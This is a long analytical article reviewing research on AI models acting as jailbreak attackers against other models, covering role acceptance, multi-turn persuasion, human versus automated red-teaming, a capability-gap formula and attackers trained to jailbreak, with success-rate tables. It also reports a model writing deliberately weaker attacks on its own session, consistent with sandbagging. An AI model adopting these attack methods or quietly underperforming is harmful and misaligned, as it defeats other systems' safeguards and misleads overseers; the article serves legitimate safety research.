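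DeepSeek-R1 refused because it misunderstood the attacker's role. Its written reasoning treated the request as an instruction to produce the harmful content itself. The model may have had little protection against acting as an attacker once it understood the role. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* later had DeepSeek-R1 conduct entire attacks from instructions alone.

Several other models agreed to help and then came to "regret" it, in the researchers' word. The workflow had a procedure for getting them to resume helping. o3 usually changed course after the target had answered, so this did little to prevent the attack. A developer who wants to close this gap needs a model whose refusal holds through the whole attack, and testing only whether it declines the opening request would miss the problem.

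Kritz and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on what each model could do, because they used the same conversation for every model and kept the workflow fixed. That is reasonable for attacking skill, but it doesn't help estimate current rates, because the models in the study are no longer current and developers have had time to train against the method. The study does establish that a model that reliably refuses harmful requests may still agree to help break another model, so developers have to train and test for refusal to attack as a separate behaviour.

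### Whether models in 2026 accept the role

More recent tests have had mixed results. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3.5-397B as both attackers and targets, without jailbreaking any of them first. Each attacker received a short description of its task and posed as a user who wanted a persuasive essay against scientific or historical consensus. The six topics were creationism, a flat earth, climate denial, the dangers of vaccines, racial differences in intelligence, and Holocaust denial. Each pairing of attacker and target had ten five-turn conversations on each topic, for a total of 540 conversations.

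The table gives the share of opening messages in which the attacker asked for the essay, then the share of conversations in which each target wrote it.

| Attacker | Accepted the role | Against Grok 4.20 | Against Qwen3.5-397B | Against Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 0% | 5% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 15% | 28% | 58% |
| Opus 4.7 | 97% | 17% | 40% | 65% |

Opus 4.7 accepted the attacker role almost every time without a jailbreak, and it had the highest overall success rate of the three. Grok 4.20 always accepted but was the weakest attacker, so a model's willingness to take the role did not predict how well it attacked.

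Because every model attacked every other, the table also helps separate a model's skill as an attacker from its resistance as a target, which self-attack rates combine. The other results indicate that Grok's 0% against itself reflects both a weak attacker and a strong safeguard, since Grok did poorly against every target and every attacker did poorly against Grok. Opus 4.7 reached 65% against its own copy because it was both the best attacker and the most compliant target.

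The essays are a much gentler test than HarmBench. Opus 4.7 wrote the requested essay in 17% of its first replies, so the attacker had no refusal to overcome there. It also often insisted on a note that the essay was one-sided, but the judge, Qwen3.5-397B, which was also one of the competitors, still counted the essay as a success. Attackers were also less willing to ask for essays on the worst topics. As an attacker, Opus 4.7 asked for Holocaust denial in 83% of its opening messages, while Qwen3.5-397B never did and asked for the essay on race and intelligence only 43% of the time.

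Refusal was common when the goals were more plainly harmful. For *ATTCK-R*, Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026) needed an attacker model for 100 goals that included malware and harassment. Most of the models they tried refused, even when the instructions said the work was safety testing. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B produced usable attacks for only 16% to 21% of the goals, depending on the target, and those attacks were typically weak. Only Qwen-3 models complied consistently.

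The two studies found nearly opposite results for Qwen models. The Qwen-3 models were the only dependable attackers in one, while the later Qwen3.5-397B refused more often than Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.20 in the other. The goals, instructions and model generations all differed, so the cause cannot be isolated, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat willingness to attack as a fixed trait of a developer's models. Rahman and colleagues also tested mostly older and smaller attackers than the leading commercial models, and did not try to persuade them over several turns. Their result is therefore compatible with the finding that a skilled tester can turn a refusing model into an attacker.

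Whether a model agrees to write an attack can depend on which of its sessions gets the request. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, tested GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as tool-using agents. After a failed attack, the targeted session explained what had gone wrong, and then either that session or a separate session of the same model wrote the next attack. Refusals rose from 13.9% of tasks when a separate session wrote the attack to 47.8% when the targeted session did, and the attack success rate fell from 63.2% to 46.2%.

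Refusal explained only part of the drop. In one of the two agent frameworks that ran GPT-5.1, the model refused in only 3.6% of tasks when it had to write attacks on its own session, yet its success still fell by more than 20 points. It wrote weaker attacks than its own diagnosis would have allowed. Kang and colleagues describe this as consistent with sandbagging, or underperforming without openly refusing, but do not claim to know the cause. In a smaller test on GPT-5.5, the separate session also did better, by 2.4 to 10.6 points. The self-attack method designed by Kritz and colleagues also uses separate sessions, so it avoids most of this resistance. A developer who checked only whether a model would help attack its own ongoing session could easily overestimate how firmly it refuses to act as an attacker.

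Unnoticed refusals by an attacker can also make a target look safer than it is. In *ADVERSA* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro was jailbroken in one of five conversations and Claude Opus 4.6 in two of five. But the attacker refused to write 3 of the 10 possible attack messages against Gemini and none of those against Claude, so Gemini faced a weaker test. Five conversations per model are also too few to rank the targets. Nogueira and colleagues had the same problem when they tested Holocaust denial. Qwen3.5-397B scored zero as the attacker, but its opening message never asked for the essay, so the score is almost no evidence about the target. A study that uses a refusal-trained attacker therefore needs to report the attacker's refusals separately from the target's.

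Researchers who can change a model's weights can also remove its refusals before measuring its skill as an attacker. Panfilov and colleagues did this to 22 open-weight models by training them further on nearly 1,500 harmful examples. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) instead took a safety-trained model and trained it directly to attack. The model's attacks improved even on kinds of goals that were not in its training. Both methods require access to the weights or to a service for training the model. An adversary who can only use commercial chatbots has to persuade one to act as the attacker or find one that agrees when asked.

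## Experiments with reasoning models that attack when instructed

Some models will attack another model when asked, without being jailbroken first. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Thilo Hagendorff, Erik Derner and Nuria Oliver gave four reasoning models written instructions to jailbreak another model, then left them to run the conversation. The study came out as a preprint in August 2025 and in *Nature Communications* in February 2026. The success rates are the same in both versions, but the published one adds a second control experiment, a comparison of the AI judges with human raters, and a test of a defence.

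### Four attackers, nine targets and 70 requests

The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. The nine targets were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 30B. All of these models now have successors.

Grok 3 generated 70 harmful requests, ten in each of seven categories such as cybercrime, poison and self-harm, and the researchers checked them by hand. In the main experiment, they put each request in the attacker's system prompt as its goal instead of sending it directly to the target. The system prompt also gave advice on planning over several turns, responding to refusals and being persuasive. Each conversation started with a plain greeting and ran for ten turns. The target could see the whole conversation, whereas a target in PAIR sees only the latest prompt. The attacker could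 reason before each message, in text hidden from the target.

The researchers ran every attacker against every target on every request, which produced 2,520 conversations and 25,200 replies. Three judges, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, scored each reply from 0 to 5. The researchers reserved 5 for guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow, and only a 5 counted as a jailbreak. They could check only some of the answers for accuracy, so a reply that scored 5 looked usable but may have been wrong.

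Hagendorff and colleagues stress that their setup is simple because one set of instructions replaces the elaborate workflows of earlier studies. But they refined those instructions through extensive pretesting, and a brief order to jailbreak the target did not seem to work without further guidance. The attacking models mostly used the persuasive techniques the instructions suggested and added little of their own. To establish this, two research assistants labelled techniques by hand in 720 conversations (the preprint gives 160), and Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled the full set. As in the experiments by Kritz and colleagues, people supplied some expertise at the start, and the models could then reuse it without further help.

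### What the 97.14% counts

The 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests got the top score of 5 at least once. Each request had 36 conversations, one for every pairing of attacker and target, for a total of 360 replies.

Individual replies scored 5 much less often, partly because attackers were supposed to start with harmless questions and work up to the real one. Top scores were most common on cybercrime, at 7.89% of replies, and least common on drugs, at 2.31%.

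Results vary greatly from target to target. This table shows seven targets. A request counts if any of the four attackers got a top score on it.

| Target | Requests with a top score, out of 70 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2 | 2.86% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 | 32.86% |
| o4-mini | 24 | 34.29% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 61.43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 30B | 50 | 71.43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 | 90% |

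The pooled rate of 97.14% is roughly the right figure for an adversary who wants an answer and doesn't care which model provides it. Such an adversary could get most of the answers from one weak target, DeepSeek-V3, which alone accounts for 63 of the 68 requests. The other eight targets together added five. The pooled rate is nearly useless to a company deciding whether its own model is safe to release, because Anthropic and DeepSeek would draw opposite conclusions from the same experiment.

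Claude 4 Sonnet refused in 50.18% of its replies and DeepSeek-V3 in 4.18%. Some of the weaker targets often added disclaimers, such as that an answer was fictional or for education only, and Grok 3 did so in 60.29% of its replies. A disclaimer leaves the instructions intact, so it doesn't protect against someone who means to use them.

Although Claude 4 Sonnet resisted the ten-turn attacks, it had the third-highest average harm score of the nine targets, 0.457, when the researchers put the 70 requests to each model directly. That score is still low, and it comes from only 70 replies, so the ranking may be partly due to chance. But the result suggests that a model's answers to direct requests are a poor guide to how well it will resist ten turns of persuasion.

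### What the attackers did after a success

The attackers' rates pool all nine targets, so each attacker had 90 replies per request in which to get a 5.

| Attacker | Requests with a top score, out of 70 | Average score over all turns | Refusals by targets, out of 6,300 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 (90%) | 1.845 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 61 (87.14%) | 2.192 | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 (71.43%) | 1.704 | 801 |
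| Qwen3 235B | 9 (12.86%) | 0.55 | 2,003 |

DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini are only two broken requests apart, well within the margin of error. They differed more in what they did after a target complied. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for deeper explanations and practical applications, and the harm scores in its conversations stayed high or rose. DeepSeek-R1 usually stopped. Sometimes it recognised that the jailbreak had worked and withdrew, citing ethical or safety concerns. At other times it summarised the target's answers instead of asking for more. This is why Grok 3 Mini has the higher average harm score although DeepSeek-R1 has slightly more broken requests, since a single score of 5 is enough for a request to count as broken.

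Gemini 2.5 Flash also tended to stop early, even though the instructions told every attacker to keep asking for more detail after a success. It often thanked the target and asked nothing further, apparently treating what it had as sufficient, and this typically kept the score below the maximum. Because it stopped early and provoked the fewest refusals of the four, its 71.43% probably understates its skill at persuasion.

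Qwen3 235B failed for more basic reasons. Although it was instructed to hide its strategy, it often revealed its planned questions or persuasion tactics to the target, which could then refuse. It also confused the roles and would start trying to prevent a jailbreak instead of carrying one out. That confusion could be a side effect of safety training, but it is not a dependable safeguard, and neither is DeepSeek-R1's misreading of the role in the experiments by Kritz and colleagues.

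DeepSeek-R1's late refusals resemble the "regret" that Kritz and colleagues saw in o3, and also came too late to matter. The attacker's instructions had stated the harmful goal from the start, so the model could have refused earlier. For reasons that are unclear, it was more likely to refuse once the harmful text appeared than when given the plan for obtaining it.

### Reasoning ability or extra tries

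Hagendorff and colleagues attribute the attacking models' success to their ability to reason, and conclude that high success rates require advanced reasoning. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the attacks worked.

In the preprint's one control experiment, the researchers put each request once, in its original wording, to each target. Almost none succeeded, and DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate of top scores, at 3 of the 70 requests. This rules out the possibility that the targets would have answered anyway. But the control differs from the main experiment in more than the absence of a reasoning model. Each target replied once to each request instead of ten times to each of four attackers, and there was no rewording, gradual build-up, response to refusals or list of persuasive techniques. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap in results, even if the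 attacker were not a reasoning model.

The number of turns alone can have a large effect. *AutoAdv* (2025), a study of an automated attack system, reports a success rate of 86% with five turns and 35% with one. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of building up gradually from the effect of having five chances to succeed.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues tried to separate such factors in *MT-JailBench* (2026). They divided five published multi-turn attacks into interchangeable parts, then compared them on 159 HarmBench requests while controlling the number of turns, retries and strategies. Some attacks lost much of their advantage when they could no longer search longer than the others. Changing the judge also altered the results substantially. After controlling for both, they found that the method of writing each message mattered most, while methods of repairing a failed message or deciding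 when to start again brought moderate gains. Repeated random sampling from one fixed strategy could work about as well as elaborate methods of inventing new strategies.

Those results support parts of both explanations. If how well each message is written matters most, a model that writes better messages should be a better attacker, and reasoning could plausibly help with that. But a larger search budget helped enough to change the ranking of the attacks, and the direct-request control did not match budgets.

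Repeating the same message does not explain the additional successes that Hagendorff and colleagues found, which must have come from different messages or a different conversation history. Chouldechova and colleagues reran an earlier experiment with 49 replies per prompt and found that the gain from repetition depended on how random the model's word choices were. The success rate of a single reply stayed at about 20% under most of the settings they tried, but the chance of at least one success in 49 rose with randomness. Hagendorff and colleagues set randomness to its minimum, so sending the same message again would usually have produced much the same reply. They also report that conversations longer than ten turns did not improve the success rate, and that all the attackers except Grok 3 Mini reached their highest scores before the tenth turn.

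The published version adds a better control. The researchers gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, a model without extended reasoning, and had it attack on a random subset of the requests. They chose it because its weak safety training made it unlikely to refuse to attack. Only 4 of the 900 replies it obtained got a top score, and the average score was 0.885.

This comparison uses the same number of turns and the same instructions, so it is evidence that DeepSeek-V3 was a worse attacker than DeepSeek-R1 or Grok 3 Mini. The gap looks larger than it is because DeepSeek-V3's result is counted per reply, while DeepSeek-R1's 90% is counted per request. With nine targets and ten turns, 900 replies amount to ten requests. DeepSeek-V3's four top scores therefore mean it succeeded on between one and four of the ten requests, or 10% to 40%. The gap is still large, but ten requests are too few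 to measure it precisely.

DeepSeek-V3 had an average score of 0.885, higher than the 0.55 of Qwen3 235B, which is a reasoning model. Reasoning is clearly not sufficient, and one weak non-reasoning attacker is not enough to show that it is necessary. The researchers had also tuned the instructions for reasoning models, and DeepSeek-V3 might have done better with instructions tuned for it. Older evidence also goes against the strong claim. In early experiments by Kritz and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke GPT-4o on 93% of requests without extended reasoning, although it had human strategies and many more cycles.

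A more convincing test would run the same model with reasoning on and off, using the same instructions, number of turns and requests. Adding a condition in which a model only rewords the request ten times, in ten separate conversations, would show how much of the success comes from varied wording alone. Without these tests, the evidence suggests that reasoning models can carry out these attacks with little scaffolding, and that reasoning probably helps by an unknown amount.

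### How much the judges' disagreements matter

The three judges agreed well by one measure and only moderately by another. The intraclass correlation, which gives credit for scores that are close together, averaged 0.883 out of a possible 1. Cohen's kappa measures how much more often two judges agree than they would by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

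Kappa averaged 0.516 and ranged from 0.469 to 0.549. If two judges would give identical scores to, say, 40% of replies by chance (an invented figure), a kappa of 0.516 means they gave identical scores to about 71%.

Kappa in its basic form is the more relevant measure here because it treats a 4 against a 5 as complete disagreement, and the success rate depends on that distinction. Moving the line between them slightly can alter the rate substantially. The preprint reports that the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash outputs with a top score rose from 3.1% to 5.7% when the researchers rescored them on a similar but more lenient scale from an earlier study.

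It is harder to say whether the judges' disagreements raise or lower the published rates. The researchers averaged the three judges' scores. If a top score means an average of 5, all three judges had to give a 5, and any disagreement would lower the success rate. But a request counts as broken after one top score in 360 replies, so even rare errors could raise the rate. If the judges wrongly gave a top score to 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, the chance of at least one such error in 360 harmless replies would be 1 − 0.99^360, or about 97%. Judge error alone could then produce the headline figure.

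The results for Claude 4 Sonnet are good evidence against that extreme case. Each request produced 40 replies from Claude, so a 1% error rate would have given about 23 of the 70 requests a false top score. Only two requests received a top score, correct or not, so the judges' error rate on Claude's replies must have been far below 1%. The evidence is weaker for other targets, because half of Claude's replies were refusals, which are easier to grade than long, partly helpful answers.

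For the published version, the three researchers also scored 100 randomly chosen replies themselves. Their average scores closely matched the judges' averages, with an intraclass correlation of 0.925. But if about 2% to 8% of replies get the top score, a random sample of 100 would include only about two to eight of them. The check therefore shows that the judges can tell harmless replies from harmful ones in general, but it provides little evidence about whether they award a 5 correctly. A sample of mostly 4s and 5s would have tested the key distinction between those two scores.

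The choice of judges is another reason for doubt. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an attacker, a target and a judge, and Grok 3 wrote the requests, answered them as a target and judged the answers. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that models favour their own output when judging, and that some judges have made more mistakes on one target than on others. They recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each target. The 100 human-scored replies cover nine targets, and about 11 replies per target is too few to do that here.

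The broad result still holds, because the difference between 2 requests for Claude 4 Sonnet and 63 for DeepSeek-V3 is far too large for plausible judging errors to explain. Llama 3.1 70B and o4-mini differ by only one request, which is too small a difference to be meaningful.

### Attackers that did not need a jailbreak

Kritz and colleagues needed a skilled tester to talk a model into attacking, but a well-written set of instructions was enough for three of the four models in this study. An adversary can therefore sometimes skip the jailbreaking step. Training a model to resist being talked into the role does not solve the problem if the model still accepts the role as an ordinary assignment. Hagendorff and colleagues also call for training models not to act as attackers, to prevent what they call "alignment regression".

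Instructing a model can be hard to distinguish from jailbreaking it, though. A brief order failed, but detailed instructions succeeded. The extra detail may have just told the attackers how to proceed, or it may have overcome their reluctance, in which case it acted partly as a jailbreak. Knowing how often each attacker refused the brief order would help to settle this.

The study also didn't test any Claude model as an attacker, so it doesn't show whether Opus 4.8 would have needed a jailbreak to play the role Pliny describes. In experiments by Nogueira and colleagues, Opus 4.7 accepted a similar role without a jailbreak, but the goal was a one-sided essay. If Claude refuses, an adversary can use another model, such as DeepSeek-R1, which succeeded on the most requests of any attacker in the study and has open weights, so the adversary can run it privately.

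If attackers are this easy to find, safety depends more on the target's defences. The published version includes a small test of a simple defence. The researchers added a fixed reminder to every message the target received, telling it to refuse firmly if any earlier message had sought or escalated towards something harmful. With DeepSeek-R1 attacking on ten random requests, 5 of 900 messages led to a top score, and the average of the highest scores reached fell to 2.552, from 4.019 in the main experiment. Those five top scores could still mean that as many as five of the ten requests succeeded. The researchers also did not establish how often the reminder would make a target refuse harmless questions, which a developer would have to know before using it.

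## Comparing attackers: people, weaker models and stronger models

Studies that hold the target fixed and change the attacker can help determine how automated attacks differ from jailbreaks that people write by hand. They can also help determine whether an older model can break a newer one, as Pliny claimed Opus 4.8 had helped to do with Fable 5.

### People and automated attacks on the same targets

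In 2024, people were far better than automated attacks at getting past models' defenses. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced testers attack four hardened versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. The testers tried 240 HarmBench requests through an ordinary chat interface. Up to three people worked on each request independently, for at most 30 minutes each. On three of the versions, their success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. On the fourth, a closed product called Cygnet, they succeeded on 70.4% of the requests, although its developers had reported that every automated attack failed.

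Those margins overstate the difference in skill. The human testers could hold a conversation, and about 92% of their successful jailbreaks took more than one turn, while each automated attack had to work in a single turn. Later model attackers can also hold conversations, so they no longer have that disadvantage. The result for Cygnet is less dated. Cygnet withstood automated attacks better than a related open defence, but people broke it more often. A developer who compared the two using only automated attacks would have chosen the one that did worse against people.

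Kritz and colleagues used nearly the same procedure to get a human baseline for their jailbroken attackers. Six testers employed by Scale AI, each with experience of two to six leading models, attempted the same 200 HarmBench requests as the models. As before, up to three people had 30 minutes each to work on a request. Testers checked one another's successes because the researchers found GPT-4o less reliable at this than their own staff.

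Kritz and colleagues report a human success rate of 98% against GPT-4o. Jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 97.5%, a difference of only about one request, but GPT-4o was too easy a target for the similar rates to show equal skill. The limits also differed, since people had up to 90 minutes per request and the models had up to 90 cycles.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) describes attacks on 12 published defences. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but attacks tailored to each one succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants used prompt injection, which is similar to jailbreaking except that the attacker wants an AI agent to take a particular action rather than give a forbidden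 answer.

The contest participants and an automated search both attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. In the search, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly rewrote earlier attempts, guided by the target's replies and a score from another model. The participants together broke all 29, while the search broke 69% using up to 800 queries for each combination.

The 100% figure counts a combination as broken if any of the hundreds of people who could attempt it succeeded, while the search had a single run. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have helped the search a good deal, because its results varied widely from run to run. Comparing the search with individuals is fairer. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them broke 75%, about two combinations more than the search, and the other two did worse than it.

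Even that comparison is rough, since people chose how much effort to spend on each combination. People also look much weaker if success is measured per submission. Against one of the defences, no more than 2.4% of human submissions succeeded on any model. But the contest attracted beginners as well as experts, and its rules rewarded short prompts, so some entrants probably submitted failed attempts to shorten an attack that already worked.

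In these conditions, a good automated attacker was about as effective as a committed individual and clearly less effective than a large group. The models in the contest are more than a year old, and a current model running the same search would probably do better.

### Cost, speed and persistence

Automation's clearest advantage is cost. The testers in the study by Li and colleagues needed an average of 12.6 to 17.3 minutes for a successful jailbreak, depending on the defence. At an assumed wage of $40 an hour, 15 minutes costs $10, not counting time spent on failed attempts. Panfilov and colleagues paid about $2,000 in fees to run model attackers against commercial targets. They tested more than 150 pairings on 50 requests each, so the fees came to less than 30 cents per request, excluding the hardware that ran the attackers.

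An attempt that costs less may also be less likely to succeed. In the contest, people as a group needed fewer queries than the search to reach the same success rate. Using fewer queries helps an attacker on a commercial service, where the provider may close the account after a long run of refused requests, but it hardly matters to someone attacking a private copy of an open-weight model.

A model can keep trying for as long as somebody pays for it, but later tries add less. The search by Nasr and colleagues usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. Kritz and colleagues found diminishing returns beyond ten cycles with the same strategy. In both cases the attacker seems to have exhausted one line of attack, and starting over would probably have helped more than another revision.

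The human studies set a 30-minute limit, but a real adversary who wants one particular answer can spend days on it. Few people could give that much attention to 200 requests. A model is therefore the more practical attacker for a developer who needs broad coverage, though the cost difference may not matter to an adversary with one goal.

### Variety, supervision and what people still supply

The evidence on the variety of automated attacks is mixed. Nasr and colleagues saw no completely new strategy in their automated search, at least at a glance, whereas Kritz and colleagues reported some attacks unlike anything people would write. Repeated runs of one model probably overlap more than attempts by a crowd of different people, because every run starts from the same training.

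Model attackers may have an advantage on technical subjects, where they may already have vocabulary and background that some human testers lack. Li and colleagues also tested a model from which researchers had tried to remove biosecurity knowledge. The human testers had no background in the field and found it hard to make progress in 30 minutes, so they got unlimited time per question and spent 240 hours in total. Their success rate at recovering answers was still 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined, but lower than on HarmBench.

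Automation removes much of the work of writing attacks, but people still have to do a good part of the checking, mainly because automated scores can be misleading. Nasr and colleagues trained one attacker on a numerical reward, and against one defence it learned to increase the reward without meaningfully defeating the defence. The researchers checked all the attacks by hand to exclude such cases. The human contest also needed supervision, because its automatic scoring sometimes failed and people had to settle the appeals.

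People also supplied many of the ideas, including the first jailbreak and the eight fallback strategies in the experiments by Kritz and colleagues. Panfilov and colleagues note that automated methods do not find some of the strategies people discover, even though these strategies work on many models. They add that people often miss strange-looking inputs that algorithms with access to a model's weights can find.

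Some researchers are trying to do without human strategies. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) describes an attacking model that receives only the written policy, or an example of the forbidden behaviour, and writes between 1,000 and 10,000 varied prompts. Relying on volume instead of expertise suits a company that tests its own model, but an adversary would have to send all those prompts through a service that may be monitored. The attacking model still draws on human ideas, because its training data presumably included a lot of what people have written about jailbreaking.

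Attacks are probably still most productive when a person finds a promising idea and a model applies it to hundreds of requests. If Pliny's account is accurate, the attack on Fable 5 worked this way, with an expert directing several agents.

### The capability gap

Researchers can study whether a weaker model can break a stronger one more easily than they can study human skill, because they can run every model under the same conditions. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs this way, drawn from 29 targets and the 22 open-weight attackers whose refusals they had removed.

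The researchers used four published attack methods, including PAIR and TAP, on 50 HarmBench requests. An attacker had about 25 tries per request with each method, and a request counted as broken if any try worked. Where they ran several methods with the same attacker and target, they kept the highest success rate. A single judge that took no part in the attacks graded all the answers.

They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from physics to law. Subtracting one exam score from another would treat every percentage point alike. But a model that improves from 90% to 95% has halved its errors, whereas a model that improves from 50% to 55% has removed only a tenth of them. The researchers therefore converted each score p, written as a number between 0 and 1, with the logit function:

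logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The capability gap is the attacker's converted score minus the target's:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

A negative gap means that the target is the more capable model. For each target, Panfilov and colleagues fitted a straight line between the gap and the logit of the success rate. Converted back to percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The median line across the targets was

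logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

For example, an attacker that scores 0.70 on the exam and a target that scores 0.80 have converted scores of 0.85 and 1.39, a gap of −0.54. Multiplying the gap by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives −1.72, which corresponds to a success rate of 15%. The table repeats the calculation for other attackers against the same target.

| Attacker's exam score | Gap to a target scoring 0.80 | Predicted share of requests broken |
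|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.98 | 8% |
| 0.70 | −0.54 | 15% |
| 0.80 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 65% |

An attacker that scores the same as its target gets answers to fewer than a third of the requests. To get answers to half of them, it must score about 0.46 higher than the target, which here means roughly 0.86. The success rate drops quickly as the attacker falls behind the target, but even a 15% rate would get answers to seven or eight of the 50 requests.

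In the study, an attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its exam score. A target's vulnerability fell as its score rose, most steeply once the target was more capable than the strongest attacker. The researchers also ran PAIR on a different set of requests, all unambiguously harmful and related to catastrophic risks. Every attacker did better on that set than on HarmBench, but stronger attackers still tended to succeed more often than weaker ones.

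The curve also predicted success rates reasonably well for models that were not used to fit it. The version fitted to the Qwen2.5 family closely matched success rates against commercial reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. These targets were all more capable than any attacker in the study, which makes this the most relevant check for an older model attacking a newer one. However, the newest targets date from spring 2025, so applying the curve to current models is an extrapolation.

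Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores on the social science and humanities parts of the exam, such as psychology and philosophy, than on the technical parts. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers may rely on persuasion and psychological insight. This is plausible, but capable models score well on nearly everything, so the exam cannot isolate the skill that matters. The choice of judge inside the attack loop made almost no difference over 25 tries. A better judge helped pick the best prompt but did not help the attacker write better ones.

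### Where the capability gap misleads

The formula uses a target's exam score, which measures how much it knows, as a stand-in for how well it resists attack. Newer models are usually more capable, but their developers have also had more time to improve the safety training. Either difference could produce the same curve, and the study cannot fully separate the two.

Four early Llama models show that safety training can matter more than capability. They resisted attack much better than their exam scores predicted, and the researchers left them out of the median line because the formula fitted them poorly. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 resisted partly because it refused too many requests, including some harmless ones, and that Llama 3 8B had been trained against similar attacks. Later Llama models followed the usual pattern.

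More capable models are not always more resistant to attack. The attackers that Hagendorff and colleagues tested broke DeepSeek-V3 far more often than they broke the older Llama 3.1 70B. In tests by Nogueira and colleagues, Opus 4.7 was both the best attacker and the most compliant target.

The exam is also a poor measure near its maximum score. Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.91 changes the gap almost three times as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.51. A few badly written questions could therefore noticeably alter the forecast for models that answer nearly everything correctly.

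Panfilov and colleagues extended the curve to people by giving a human tester an assumed score of 0.898. They concluded that human testers will become less effective as models pass that level. This is the weakest part of the study, because an exam score is a doubtful measure of how well a person can jailbreak models, and the formula fits existing results badly. Human testers broke GPT-4o on 98% of requests. For a person at 0.898, the formula gives that success rate only against a target that scores about 0.37, which is the level of a small open-weight model far less capable than GPT-4o.

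Some of the mismatch may come from the extra time those testers had, since three people with half an hour each can do more than 25 automated tries can. People also carry what they learn from one request to the next, whereas the simulated attackers started each request from scratch. The forecast may prove right that human testers will become less useful, but it is not a reliable guide to when they will stop being useful.

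### Small attackers that gain from training

The formula also assumes that a model's attacking skill follows from its general capability. Training a model specifically to attack can make this assumption false. In the Slingshot study (2026), such training raised a small attacker's success rate against one tool-using model from 1.7% to 67%. The attacker's exam score would probably change little, so the formula would not predict most of the improvement.

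Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Red-TTT*, tested a small attacker, Qwen2.5-7B, on four targets. This model scored only about 0.46 on the exam in the tests by Panfilov and colleagues. The attacker had 120 tries at each HarmBench request, and in one condition its weights stayed fixed. In the other, the researchers updated the weights between rounds according to how well earlier attempts had scored, then reset them before the next request. The updates raised average success from 55.9% to 72.4% with the same number of tries.

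The results on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model and the newest of the four targets, show how the effects of training and repetition combine. Hu and colleagues tested the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B and a version that other researchers had trained to write jailbreaks.

| Attacker | One try | 120 tries, fixed weights | 120 tries, updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen2.5-7B | 5.5% | 27.0% | 44.0% |
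| Version already trained to attack | 14.0% | 58.5% | 76.5% |

With 120 tries and fixed weights, the earlier training added 31.5 points, nearly twice the gain from updating the ordinary model during the attack. Other researchers had trained the earlier version in 2025, before DeepSeek-V4-Pro existed, so the skill carried over to a newer target. Panfilov and colleagues had cited evidence that trained attackers often transfer poorly to newer models. This result is a counterexample, but it covers only one target.

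An adversary could use both kinds of training without access to the target's weights. They would need the weights of the attacking model, which are available for any open-weight model, and a way to send prompts to the target and read its answers.

These rates are far above what the capability gap would predict. Assuming DeepSeek-V4-Pro would score 0.85 on the exam, the formula gives Qwen2.5-7B a success rate of under 2%. Yet the ordinary model succeeded on 19% of requests with PAIR and 16.5% with TAP, two of the methods the formula is based on. Part of the excess may come from the larger number of tries, 120 instead of about 25, and part from the target, since DeepSeek's models have also been easy to break in other tests. The attacker's training cannot explain it, because this version was not trained for the task.

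The experiment may overstate the updated attacker's improvement, because the reward that guided the updates included the confidence of a classifier that also helped decide whether an attack had succeeded. The attacker may therefore have learned partly to score well with that classifier. Kritz and colleagues avoided this risk by hiding their final judge's verdicts. A new judge, or people with relevant expertise, could determine how much of the 16.5-point average gain is real.

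This doubt does not apply in quite the same way to the comparison between one try and 120 tries by an attacker with fixed weights, because no training rewarded that attacker for pleasing the classifier. More tries still give a judge more chances to make a mistake. Averaged over all targets and starting points, success rose from about 8.5% with one try to 55.9% with 120, so repetition contributed considerably more than the updates did.

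### Last year's model against this year's

An older model that attacks a newer one with a standard method and about two dozen tries will probably fail on most requests but succeed on a substantial minority. The 15% in the worked example is a reasonable central guess for a modest gap between models with similar safety training. The true rate could be several times higher or lower, because developers' safety training differs so much.

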